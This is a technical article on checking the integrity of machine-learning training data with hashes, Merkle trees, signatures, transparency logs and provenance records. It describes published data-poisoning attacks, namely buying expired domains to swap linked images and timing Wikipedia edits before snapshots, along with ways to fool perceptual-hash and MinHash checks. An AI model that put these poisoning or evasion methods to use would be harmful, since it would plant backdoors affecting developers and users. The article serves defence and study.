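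Many developers rely on whatever checks their software performs. As of late 2025, the datasets library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts public datasets and models, compared the number of records in each part of a dataset with the number its publisher had recorded. This comparison can reveal an incomplete download, but not a rewritten caption. The library verified the checksums of downloaded files only if the user asked it to. On later runs, it used a local copy without hashing it again.

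TensorFlow Datasets, a similar library from Google, compared the SHA-256 hashes of downloads with recorded values and stopped with an error if they differed. Torchvision, the image library for the PyTorch framework, used MD5 for many of its built-in datasets, even though MD5 is weak against collisions.

Storage services mostly check for accidental damage. Since the end of 2024, Amazon's client software for its S3 storage service has by default sent a CRC checksum with each upload, which the service can use to detect damage in transit. But anyone with permission to overwrite a file can upload an altered version, and the software will compute a correct checksum for that too.

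These defaults can change between versions. A developer can test the installed version by changing one byte in a copy of a stored file and seeing whether a training job that reads the copy fails.

### What agencies and regulators ask for

The most specific official advice comes from joint guidance published in May 2025 by six agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. It recommends checksums and cryptographic hashes for data in storage and in transit (Australian Cyber Security Centre edition, 2025). Developers should sign a dataset when they take it in, and anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision. If a developer resizes or crops an image and keeps the result, the new version should be a separate entry with a note of what changed.

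The guidance adds steps for datasets that list web addresses. Curators should publish a hash of every item on the list. Users should check each item as they download it and discard any that fail. Curators should also periodically fetch the items again and remove or flag any that have changed.

For stored training data, the agencies recommend a signed database that allows additions but no silent edits. The developer should verify the database's certificate each time a training run accesses it. If the check fails, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how often to repeat checks on stored data or how many records to sample.

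Its advice on telling an attack from ordinary drift is weaker. Drift is a gradual change in the data a system receives in use, such as when customers start asking about new products. The agencies suggest that slow changes in performance probably indicate drift and abrupt ones probably indicate an attack. But a backdoor may cause neither kind of change, as in the PoisonForge experiments, where standard test scores barely moved. Monitoring performance is useful, but it can't replace checking the data.

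Binding rules are less specific about data checks. For high-risk AI systems, Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 15*) requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It doesn't mention hashes, so a developer may choose another method but has to be able to defend the choice.

The article doesn't apply yet. Under the new dates in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users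 of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should release hashes of model components and record the address and date of public web pages they use for training, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025).

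The government intended the code to feed into a European standard, which ETSI adopted in December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to release hashes for any model components they make available to others. It does not explicitly require hashes for training data, but developers must have tools to track and authenticate their assets, and hashing the datasets is an obvious way to do this. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

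Hashing the finished model doesn't protect it from earlier tampering with the data. If someone altered the 250 records before training, the developer would publish a correct hash of a backdoored model. ETSI seems aware of this problem, since it expects developers to discover poisoned data after training, if at all. It therefore asks for the web address and collection date, so that a developer who hears of an attack on a website can check whether the dataset includes the affected pages. A hash of each page would help establish which version the developer collected.

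### After a mismatch

The developer should first stop any job that uses the affected data and prevent new ones from starting. The developer should also quarantine the altered files where nobody can edit them or train on them. Overwriting them with a fresh copy would destroy evidence, including the altered records and when the files changed. The access logs should be saved at the same time, since many systems delete them after a few weeks.

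Next, a second machine should read the quarantined files and compute the hashes again. The developer also has to confirm that the reference hash is genuine, because an intruder may have changed it instead of the data. The developer can do this by comparing the hash with a backup or verifying a signature on it.

The developer then needs a clean copy, from a backup or the supplier, that matches the original reference hash. A Merkle tree narrows the comparison down to the records that differ, and the developer can look at what changed in them. Several innocent causes leave recognisable patterns:

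| Possible cause | Typical pattern | How to confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete transfer | The file is shorter than it should be | Transfer the file again and hash it |
| Failing disk or memory | Repeated readings differ, or one contiguous stretch contains nonsense | Use another machine and look at the hardware's error log |
| Format conversion | Every file that went through one program differs, but the content looks the same | Run the same conversion on the clean copy |
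| Planned correction | The differences correspond to an entry in the change log | Ask the person who made the change, and repeat it |
| Different hashing settings | Every record differs at once | Hash the data again with the original settings |

The developer should test a plausible explanation for a mismatch by trying to reproduce the change, because an attacker may hide a few alterations among many innocent ones. If a software update seems to have re-encoded 5,000 images, applying the same update to the clean copies should produce files whose hashes match those of the files now in storage. If 4,750 match and 250 don't, the update doesn't explain those 250.

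The clean copy also helps show where the change happened. If the supplier's delivery matched its manifest on arrival and the developer's reference hashes date from the same day, someone changed the records while the developer held them.

The change could have happened at any time after the last successful check, so any model trained on the data since then is suspect unless its training program hashed each record when reading it. The developer can search the model for unwanted behaviour, but a backdoor with an unknown trigger is hard to find, so retraining on clean data is safer if the alterations look deliberate.

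Under ETSI's standard, operators should be able to restore "a known good state", and developers and operators must create and test a recovery plan. For data, that means keeping at least one clean copy that no person or program with access to the main copy can overwrite. If no clean copy survives, the developer can drop the affected records. Losing 250 records out of 1,048,576 will rarely matter, though it may if they were most of the examples of a rare category.

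After a mismatch, the developer should replace the reference hash only after explaining every difference, preferably with a second person's approval, and should keep the old hash. Computing a new reference hash from the stored files would end the alarm, but if those files contain an attacker's changes, every later check will accept them as valid.

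## Data collected from the web: when the original keeps changing

Many web datasets are lists of addresses of images or pages, each paired with information such as a caption. The user runs a program that downloads whatever each address returns. This data is harder to check than stored files because the originals are on other people's websites. The owners can change them at any time, and mostly do so for harmless reasons.

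### Datasets published as addresses

LAION-5B, a list of about five billion captioned images, helped train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The images take up several hundred terabytes, which is expensive to host, and republishing other people's images raises copyright and privacy problems. LAION-5B's 2023 successor, CommonPool, has 12.8 billion entries. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that users downloaded CommonPool and the related DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. Anyone who wanted the images still had to fetch them from the web.

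The curator therefore sees an image on one date, and the user sees whatever is at the same address months or years later. If an attacker takes over the address in between, the user receives a poisoned image, while the list and its hash stay the same. The list may change too. In August 2024, LAION removed links to child sexual abuse material and reissued the dataset as Re-LAION-5B, so developers should record which version they used.

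Many links stop working. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found about 10% of LAION-5B's links dead. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) describes a larger crawl that had tried about 372 million DataComp addresses by April 2026 and received a file from 76.1% of them. Servers refused access to 6.5% and reported another 6.4% missing. Another 2.9%, or nearly 11 million addresses, had domain names that no longer resolved.

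Those 76.1% include every file that arrived, whatever it showed. *Theia* (2026), which describes rebuilding part of the image dataset Incidents1M, warns of error pages saved as images. Its downloader keeps only files it has received completely, and it replaces each dead link with another from the list until it has 100,000 images. This catches broken downloads but can't show that a complete image is the one the curator saw. Two people who run the program a year apart may end up with different datasets.

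### Buying part of a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an attacker could replace images that a dataset links to. Domain names are rented, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name and decide what its addresses return. The team looked up every domain in ten datasets and found that expired domains had hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (roughly 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (roughly 75,000 images).

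Even a new dataset can include expired domains. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some owners to let their domains lapse.

This kind of attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker takes over the domain. To find out how many there were, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

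The attacker can't edit the captions, which are part of the published list. So in a local simulation on LAION-400M, the team chose images whose existing captions suited the attack and replaced 1,000 of them for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model misclassified six of ten target images as intended. In a second test, a safety filter flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsafe.

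The team also searched for signs that someone had already done this, by looking for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. They found nothing malicious in either dataset. In Conceptual Captions 3M, the one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. For LAION-400M, they could inspect only a sample of the changed domains, so they could have missed a small attack.

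### Adding a hash to each address

The defence, which the agencies' joint guidance also recommends, is to publish a SHA-256 hash of each image next to its address, so that the downloader can discard any file that doesn't match. An attacker who buys the domain then gains nothing, because they would need a poisoned image with the same hash (a second preimage), which is infeasible to find with any known method.

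After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers added these hashes to six of the ten datasets: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini's team also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains.

Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks downloads against them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. LAION-5B's earlier hashes covered only the text of each image's web address and caption, so they would have matched even if the image had changed.

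The hash also has to come from the curator's original download. A maintainer who discarded the images and added hashes years later would have to download the images again, so the new hashes would match any that had been poisoned in the meantime. The download program must also check each file before editing it. CommonPool's download script blurs faces by default, so the saved image can fail the hash check even if no one has tampered with the original.

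Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks, and that MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC had also appeared without hashes since they first published the attack. Their reply is convincing as a description of practice. Later releases have been mixed. CommonPool's table includes a hash for each image, and the maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) avoid the problem by storing the images themselves, which they can do because they understand the images to be in the public domain.

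### What an exact check discards

A strict hash check discards a lot of good data, which gives maintainers a reason to leave hashes out or make them optional. Carlini and colleagues had kept a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M and fetched the same addresses again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

Of the 2.9 million images that could still be downloaded, 1.8 million had changed, so a strict hash check discards 62% of the available images. Counting the dead links as well, the user is left with a third of the original dataset. Most of the changes were probably harmless, since recompressing an image or replacing it with a sharper version changes its hash.

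So many false alarms also make the mismatches nearly useless as evidence of an attack. If 250 of the 1.8 million changed images were poisoned, an investigator would have to check about 7,200 mismatches for each poisoned image. The strict check would still keep all 250 out of the training set, but it would also discard every other changed image.

More recent figures come from *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026), a list of 122 million texts from German academic websites. The list contains addresses and text hashes but not the texts, because European copyright law leaves it unclear whether the researchers may redistribute them. On 3 August 2026, the researchers tried to recover 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDF files from the list and weighted the results to represent the whole collection.

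| Data | Collected | Downloaded again | Still available | Exact match, as a share of all entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conceptual Captions 3M images | By 2018 | 2023 | 88% | 33% (file) |
| RefinedGAW web pages | 2012–2025 | 2026 | 36% | 5% (extracted text) |
| RefinedGAW PDF files | 2012–2025 | 2026 | 40% | 23% (file), 8% (extracted text) |

The two PDF figures differ because Idahl and colleagues hash the text that a neural network reads from the page images, and the network doesn't always produce the same text from the same file. Of the PDFs that were still bit-for-bit identical, only 36% yielded the stored text. A hash of the PDF itself would have avoided these false alarms. For web pages, hashing the extracted text may cause fewer false alarms than hashing the file, since a rotating banner changes the file but may leave the extracted article intact.

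Downloading soon after collection reduces the losses. Idahl and colleagues could still fetch 75% of the web pages from the June 2025 crawl, compared with 19% of those from February 2013. The surviving data therefore overrepresents recent pages and stable websites. A developer who applies a strict check should find out what kinds of material it removed, especially if a rare category depends on a few old sites.

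A developer who needs to keep most of the data could keep some of the mismatches and check the riskiest ones more closely. Changed images on domains with new owners, which Carlini and colleagues searched for, would be a sensible place to start. This check would miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying the domain.

### Why perceptual hashes don't solve the problem

Because a perceptual hash tolerates resizing and re-encoding, it seems like a natural replacement for SHA-256 here. COYO-700M's publishers included one for each image, using a method called pHash. A typical version works as follows:

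1. The program converts the picture to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the small picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine ripples. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength.
3. It keeps 64 coefficients, all for broad patterns.
4. It finds their median and writes a 1 for each coefficient above it and a 0 for each of the others.

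The result is 64 bits long. To compare two images, the program counts the bits that differ. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), for example, treats two images as near-duplicates if at most 4 bits differ.

Resizing has little effect on the hash because the first step shrinks every picture to the same size. Re-encoding a JPEG also has little effect because it mainly changes fine detail, and the hash uses only the broad patterns. A coefficient very close to the median may still cross it and flip a bit, so the comparison needs some tolerance. Heavy cropping moves everything in the picture and can flip many bits.

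With a tolerance of 4 bits, the check accepts 679,121 of the 2⁶⁴ possible values for each image, so an unrelated picture will rarely pass by accident.

A perceptual hash is much easier to fool deliberately than SHA-256. Even a slight change to a picture changes its SHA-256 value completely, so an attacker can't tell whether the change brought it any closer to the target. A perceptual hash changes gradually, so an attacker who knows the published value can keep adjusting a poisoned picture and measuring the distance between the two hashes until the picture passes. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that switching to perceptual hashes would keep more of the data but wouldn't meaningfully prevent their attack.

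A backdoor trigger can be a small patch or a faint texture, and shrinking the picture to 32 × 32 pixels removes much of that detail before the program computes the hash. An attacker could therefore add a trigger to the original photograph, and it could pass the check without further adjustment. Setting the tolerance to zero would reject more re-encoded pictures, but the hash still wouldn't cover the missing detail.

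Comparing feature fingerprints has a similar weakness, since an attacker can optimise a picture against the model that computes them. It may not reduce the number of alarms either. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M images using vectors from the image model CLIP. With a strict threshold, they counted 183 million changed images, about 45% of the dataset, nine months after its release.

Perceptual hashes are still useful for sorting files that have failed an exact check. They can quickly separate re-encoded photographs from advertisements and error pages, which leaves less for a person to investigate. But a developer shouldn't accept a changed file from an untrusted website just because its perceptual hash matches.

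### Comparing whole datasets with MinHash

Two downloads of the same list will rarely be identical, so a developer may want to know how much they overlap. *Datasig* (2025), a prototype from the software security company Trail of Bits, estimates the overlap from a short signature of each dataset. The company calls this signature a fingerprint, though it isn't embedded in the data.

Datasig first hashes every record, which turns each dataset into a set of hash values. The quantity it estimates is the Jaccard similarity of two sets A and B, the number of records they share divided by the number of different records they contain together:

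J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The estimate uses a method called MinHash. In its standard form, a program applies a second hash function to every value in set A and keeps only the smallest result, then does the same for set B. Taking both sets together, each record is equally likely to produce the smallest result. The two minima agree exactly when that record belongs to both sets, so they agree with probability J. The program repeats this with k different functions and uses the share of agreements as its estimate:

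Ĵ = (number of agreeing minima) / k

The standard error is √(J(1 − J)/k), which is largest when J is one half. With k = 400, that maximum is 2.5 percentage points, so two standard errors equal the 5% margin that Trail of Bits give. They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When they compared the full training set with half of it, the true similarity was 50% and the estimate was 52.5%. When they compared the test set with a merged set that contained it, the true similarity was 14.28% and the estimate was 13%.

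This precision is far too low to detect a small alteration. In the running example, if someone alters 250 of the 1,048,576 records, the old and new datasets share 1,048,326 of their 1,048,826 distinct records, a similarity of 99.952%. The chance that all 400 minima agree is 0.99952 to the power of 400, or about 83%, so the two signatures will usually be identical.

Any disagreement between the signatures proves that the datasets differ. But making a disagreement 99% likely would take about 9,700 hash functions, whereas a 32-byte Merkle root reveals the same change with near certainty. An attacker who knows the functions can also avoid detection altogether. At most 400 records supply the minima, so the attacker can leave those records unchanged and replace others with records that don't produce a new minimum.

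Datasig also raises the same false alarms as exact hashes, because it begins by hashing each record exactly. The two downloads of Conceptual Captions 3M share 1.1 million images out of 5.1 million distinct ones (3.3 + 2.9 − 1.1). Their similarity under Datasig would be about 22%, even though most of the pictures probably look the same.

Trail of Bits suggests using signatures to check whether a model's training data included compromised data. This could work if the developer compares the training set with a known bad dataset that makes up a large part of it. A few hundred bad records in a large corpus would fall within the margin of error. The method is better suited to tasks such as checking whether two models share most of their training data, which it can do without anyone exchanging the data.

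### When the poison arrives before the hash

Some web datasets come as complete copies. Wikipedia, for example, publishes regular snapshots of all its articles, and many developers train language models on them. Everyone who downloads a snapshot gets the same files, so a hash protects it well after that. But Carlini and colleagues' second attack, frontrunning, puts the poison in the snapshot itself.

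Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contains when it is copied. In 2022, researchers found that the snapshots started on published dates and copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied. Editors might remove the edit an hour later, but it would stay in the snapshot, and every user's copy would still match the snapshot's hash.

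The attacker has to time the edit carefully, because an early edit may be undone before the snapshot and a late one misses it. The team used 18 months of edit records to estimate how long harmful edits survive, and combined this with the error in their predicted copying times. They made no edits themselves. With the best timing, 6.5% of attempted edits to English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. The median for other languages was 8.2%, with a range from 0.95% to 25.3%.

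These figures are cautious for a single edit, because the team always assumed the copying time least favourable to the attacker. They are less realistic for a large campaign, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts. At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to place 250 poisoned articles, and editors would probably notice that many edits. Poisoning a few chosen articles looks easier, especially in a language with few moderators.

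Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the timing. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody knows when an article's turn will come. If moderators take a time Δ to remove a bad edit and the whole snapshot takes a time T, a single edit is in place at the right moment with a probability of about Δ/T. The share of articles protected is then:

1 − Δ/T

The team measured an average Δ of 2.5 hours, so spreading the snapshot over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles. English Wikipedia's snapshots already took nearly a day, so the main change would be to capture articles in random order. The protection is weaker if the attacker uses many accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it.

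The second proposal is to copy the articles, wait, and then apply any corrections that trusted moderators make during the wait. Extending the time for review from five minutes to a day would cut the share of harmful edits left in the snapshot from 50% to 10%. Only trusted moderators' corrections should count, because otherwise an attacker could delete good material during the wait.

A developer could apply the same idea without Wikipedia's help. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so the developer can wait a few days after taking a snapshot, look for articles whose copied version was soon reverted, and replace or drop them. The developer should hash the snapshot only after making these corrections.

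Neither delay catches an edit that looks correct to a human reader, and both depend on moderators. General web crawls such as Common Crawl have no moderators, and most of their pages have no earlier trusted copy. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and caption only if they appear together on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control more sites, but the crawl would lose material that appears in only one place, which is much of what makes it useful.

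All these defences also assume that the maintainer is honest and gives everyone the same list and hashes. A hacked maintainer could send one user a different version, so Carlini and colleagues recommend recording the lists in public logs.

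## Who vouches for the hash: signatures, public logs and provenance records

An intruder who can replace an archive on a supplier's website can often replace the hash posted beside it. Keyed hashes don't suit a public dataset, because anyone who can check one can also forge one. The developer needs a value that anyone can check but only the supplier can produce.

### Signing the manifest

A digital signature meets this need with two keys. The supplier signs with a private key and publishes the matching public key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can practically produce one without the private key. The supplier signs the manifest rather than the data, because the manifest's hashes already cover every record. In the running example, a 64-byte signature on a manifest that contains the Merkle root protects the whole 105-gigabyte dataset.

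The developer first verifies the signature on the manifest, then hashes the delivered data and compares the results with the manifest. A program that stops after verifying the signature has confirmed that the supplier signed the manifest, but not that the delivered data matches it.

The manifest should also state the dataset's name, version and number of records. The version lets the developer detect a replay of old data with its old manifest, but only if they know which version is current.

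The public key needs protection too, since a key posted next to the dataset is as easy to replace as a hash. Usually, a certificate authority that the verifier already trusts issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a named organisation. A developer with only eight suppliers can instead collect each supplier's public key in person when they sign the contract.

### Stolen keys and false dates

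Someone who steals a supplier's private key can sign a poisoned manifest, and the signature check will pass. When the supplier notices the theft, it revokes the key by publishing a notice that the key should no longer be accepted. The notice protects only verifiers that check for it. Some software never does, or accepts the key anyway when it can't reach the server that holds the notices.

Revoking a key also casts doubt on its older signatures. Suppose the supplier signs a delivery on 3 March, a thief copies the key on 10 May, and the supplier finds out on 1 June. The thief can set a computer's clock back and sign a second manifest dated 3 March. The developer has two valid signatures with the same date and can't tell which is genuine. Stokes and colleagues also warn that an attacker may control the clock a signer relies on.

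A timestamp authority can help a developer identify signatures made before a thief stole the supplier's signing key. The supplier sends the authority a hash of each signature, and the authority adds the current time, signs the result and sends it back. This proves that the signature existed by that time. The thief can't get a backdated timestamp, so the developer can keep trusting signatures timestamped before the theft and recheck the rest. Often nobody knows when the theft happened, so the supplier has to set the cutoff at the last date on which it can show that the key was safe.

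Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub, and the service issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, for a new key. The signing program then signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and discards the key. This leaves no key to steal, but someone who takes over the account can still sign in its owner's name. The owner can discover this by watching the log for unfamiliar entries.

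The verifier has to specify whose signature to expect. In the examples from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user gives the verification program both the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that vouches for it. A script that accepted any valid Sigstore signature would also accept an attacker's, because anyone can open an account.

### Catching a curator who publishes two versions

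A curator can sign two different manifests for the same version. A dishonest curator, or an intruder with the curator's key, could send 999 laboratories a clean version 2.0 and one laboratory a poisoned version 2.0. Both signatures would verify, and the targeted laboratory would have no reason to compare its copy with anyone else's.

A transparency log exposes the second manifest. It is a public list that people can add to, but they can't change or remove entries without detection. Web browsers already use such logs to help catch certificates issued to impostors. If users accept a manifest only with proof that it is in the log, the curator has to log the poisoned manifest too, and anyone who reads the log can see two entries for version 2.0.

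The log is a Merkle tree whose leaves are the entries in order of arrival. The operator periodically signs a checkpoint, which consists of the current root and the number of entries. To show that the log contains a manifest, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, just as a developer can for a record in a dataset. In a log with a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

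A consistency proof shows that the operator hasn't rewritten earlier entries. Suppose the log has four entries, with the root h₁₂₃₄, and two more arrive. The new root is:

H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆)

The operator sends h₅₆ to a user who kept the old root. The user hashes the old root together with h₅₆ and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2, the two would not match. The length of the proof grows only logarithmically with the size of the log.

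A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, one for the targeted laboratory and one for everybody else. Each log is consistent with its own past, so the proofs pass for both. The laboratory can detect the deception by comparing its checkpoint with those of other users, because logs with different entries have different roots.

Some logs use independent witnesses to spare users this work. A witness signs a checkpoint only after confirming that the checkpoint extends the last one it signed. If users require signatures from k of the n witnesses, any two accepted checkpoints have at least 2k − n witnesses in common. If they require four of five, an operator would need at least three dishonest witnesses to show users two conflicting logs.

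Someone still has to read the log. Users can look for duplicate version numbers, but only the curator can recognise a forged entry that has no duplicate. An entry usually contains just a hash, so a reader who finds two entries for the same version needs both copies of the data to see what differs.

### Schemes for AI data and models

Several schemes apply these methods to AI. Stokes and colleagues at Microsoft proposed VAMP in 2021. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a standard for attaching signed histories to photographs and videos, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends that standard to AI. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) supports a scheme for signing models. In-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) were designed for ordinary software, but a data pipeline can use them too.

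| Scheme | What the signature covers | Who signs | What a verifier checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VAMP | A manifest with hashes of the data and labels, and links to the manifests of earlier versions | The dataset's creator or the model's trainer | The signature and the hashes, plus a ledger receipt if there is one |
| C2PA credential | Statements about a file, including its hash and the files it came from | The creator's software, on the creator's behalf | The signature, the hash and the credentials of the source files |
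| OpenSSF Model Signing | A list of files with their paths and hashes | The publisher | The signature, the signer's identity and each file's hash |
| In-toto | A record of one processing step, with input and output hashes | Whoever carried out the step | That the right people did every required step and that the hashes connect |
| SLSA provenance | A description of how a build service made a file | The build service | The signature, the file's hash, and whether the service and inputs were the expected ones |

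In VAMP, a manifest can sit inside the dataset file or next to it. Each manifest can point to others, so a fine-tuned model's manifest can lead to the pretrained model and to the manifests of its data. VAMP also records manifests in a ledger that runs inside protected parts of processors. The ledger returns a receipt that lets a user confirm the entry without querying the ledger. The ledger also preserves the order of publication, so nobody has to rely on a signer's clock.

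Stokes and colleagues implemented VAMP as a web service but didn't report any attacks on it. For its speed, they refer to tests of an earlier system for news media. They also assume that the service, its computers and software tools, the ledger and the certificate authorities are secure, so the design can't handle an intruder on a machine that creates manifests.

The VAMP paper contrasts its system with statistical detectors of poisoned data, which miss some attacks and raise false alarms. The contrast is fair only for data changed after signing, so the paper goes too far in concluding that authenticated hashes assure a system's integrity.

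C2PA's guidance cites the VAMP paper and adopts much of its structure. A dataset in a single file gets one credential. For a dataset in many files, a top-level credential lists each file as an "ingredient", and a listed photograph may have its own credential. Most dataset formats can't hold a credential, so it goes in a separate file. The guidance recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation data, because an attacker can do harm by moving records between them. A model's credential at each saved training checkpoint can list the previous checkpoint and the dataset.

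The guidance's examples need checking before developers copy them. In the examples, a model's structure, parameters and training data all have the same hash, which must be a placeholder, and one entry names SHA-1 as the hash function. The sample dataset has one video in each of its three parts, far fewer than the millions of records in a real training set. The standard is also still developing. Version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), came out in January.

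OpenSSF Model Signing has the clearest evidence of adoption. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), it works with models of any format or size, and publishers can sign with Sigstore, a self-signed certificate or their own key pair. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), published that June, describes the file format.

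NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF reports that its partners have also built the scheme into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. These are the participants' own accounts, and the number of signed models is weak evidence of how many users verify them. Most download scripts ignored the hashes for the face datasets, and users could ignore signatures in the same way.

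This adoption also concerns finished models rather than their training data. According to Google (2025), a signature lets users verify that an application runs exactly the model its developers created. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* also lists help against dataset poisoning as a benefit, but signing helps only against changes made afterward. A developer could use the same software to sign a folder of training data, since it can hash any file, but a mismatch would identify only the altered file, not which records in it had changed.

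In-toto covers the steps between the original data and the finished product. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the required steps, who may carry out each one and which outputs each may pass on. Each person or program then signs a record of the step it performed. Verification fails if a required record is missing or signed by the wrong party, or if the files break the layout's rules. In-toto also defines a general format for signed statements, called attestations, which both SLSA and OpenSSF Model Signing use. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts in-toto, gave it the foundation's highest maturity status in April 2025.

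SLSA grades how far a verifier can trust a record of a software build. At build level 1, the record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service has to sign it, and at level 3 the service must also keep its signing key out of reach of the build's scripts. A data team could run its cleaning program on such a service and get a signed record of the result. But even level 3 doesn't require a complete list of inputs, so the record could omit one of the eight suppliers' deliveries. In late 2025, SLSA had requirements for source code and builds but none specifically for datasets.

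### Walking back through the stages

Suppose the running example passes through five stages before training. At each stage, the responsible team signs the Merkle roots of its input and output, along with the program's version and settings, and gets a timestamp. The team also keeps the record hashes and a copy of the output. The table gives the first four characters of each root.

| Stage | Signer | Input | Output | Timestamp |
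| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | Supplier 5 | None | a41f | 3 March |
| Merging the eight deliveries | Data team | a41f and seven others | 90d2 | 5 March |
| Correcting captions | Contractor | 90d2 | 3be8 | 20 March |
| Resizing images | Data team | 3be8 | 7c16 | 22 March |
| Packing into training files | Training team | e05b | 58a9 | 26 March |

In April, the developer begins to suspect the data. An investigator verifies all the signatures, then hashes the training files and gets 58a9, so nobody has altered them since packing. The packing record gives e05b as the input, but the data team signed 7c16 as the output of resizing. The data must have changed between those two signatures, which puts the change between 22 and 26 March.

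The investigator compares the record hashes under 7c16 and e05b and finds 250 altered records, all from supplier 5. The earlier roots match at every handover, back to the value that supplier 5 signed, and the saved copies contain intact versions of the 250 records. Supplier 5 never supplied or handled the altered versions, so blaming it would be wrong. The investigator should instead look at who had access to the storage during those four days. The records can't show whether an intruder or someone on the training team made the change.

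A dishonest packer could have avoided this mismatch by signing 7c16 as the input and packing altered records anyway. All the roots would then connect. To check, the investigator can rerun the packing program on the saved copy of the resized data. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, a result other than 58a9 means the recorded program and settings don't account for the training files. The contractor's work is harder to check. People chose the new captions, so someone has to read the changes.

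Suppose the data team left no record of the resizing. The contractor signed 3be8 and the training team signed e05b, but resizing changes every image, so the two roots would differ even without tampering. The tampering could have happened at any time between 20 and 26 March, and the people who ran the resizing program are now among the possible culprits. If they remember the exact version and settings, the investigator can resize the contractor's output again and compare the result with the packing team's input. This identifies the 250 altered records but doesn't show whether they changed during resizing or afterwards.

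An attacker inside a stage may leave out the provenance record on purpose, so each stage should refuse data that arrives without one. Finding the gap on 22 March would have been much better than finding it in April, because the data team could then have simply repeated the work.

If someone poisoned the 250 records before supplier 5 signed its delivery, every root matches, so comparing roots doesn't reveal the tampering. Once someone identifies the bad records by other means, the investigator can trace their identifiers back through the stages and show that the records were already in the delivery.

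Supplier 5 can't plausibly claim that the developer altered the records later, because its signature covers them. But it may not have known about the poison, which could have come from a website it copied or one of its contractors. Someone may also have stolen its key and used it to sign the records. The investigator can trace the poison further back only if supplier 5 kept signed records of how it collected the data.

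Stokes and colleagues point out that a provenance graph can be followed in both directions, so the developer can also trace forward from supplier 5's delivery to find every other dataset and model that used it.

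## Proving which data a model was trained on

A developer can store a dataset in which every record matches the signed manifest and still train a model on different data. The training program might skip one supplier's records or read 250 extra ones from another folder. To rule this out, a verifier needs evidence that the training run used every record in the committed dataset and no other data.

A developer that trusts its own training program can rely on hashing each record as it loads. But a customer or regulator has no reason to trust a log that the developer wrote, and needs a way to check the training itself.

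### Berghoff's signed training record

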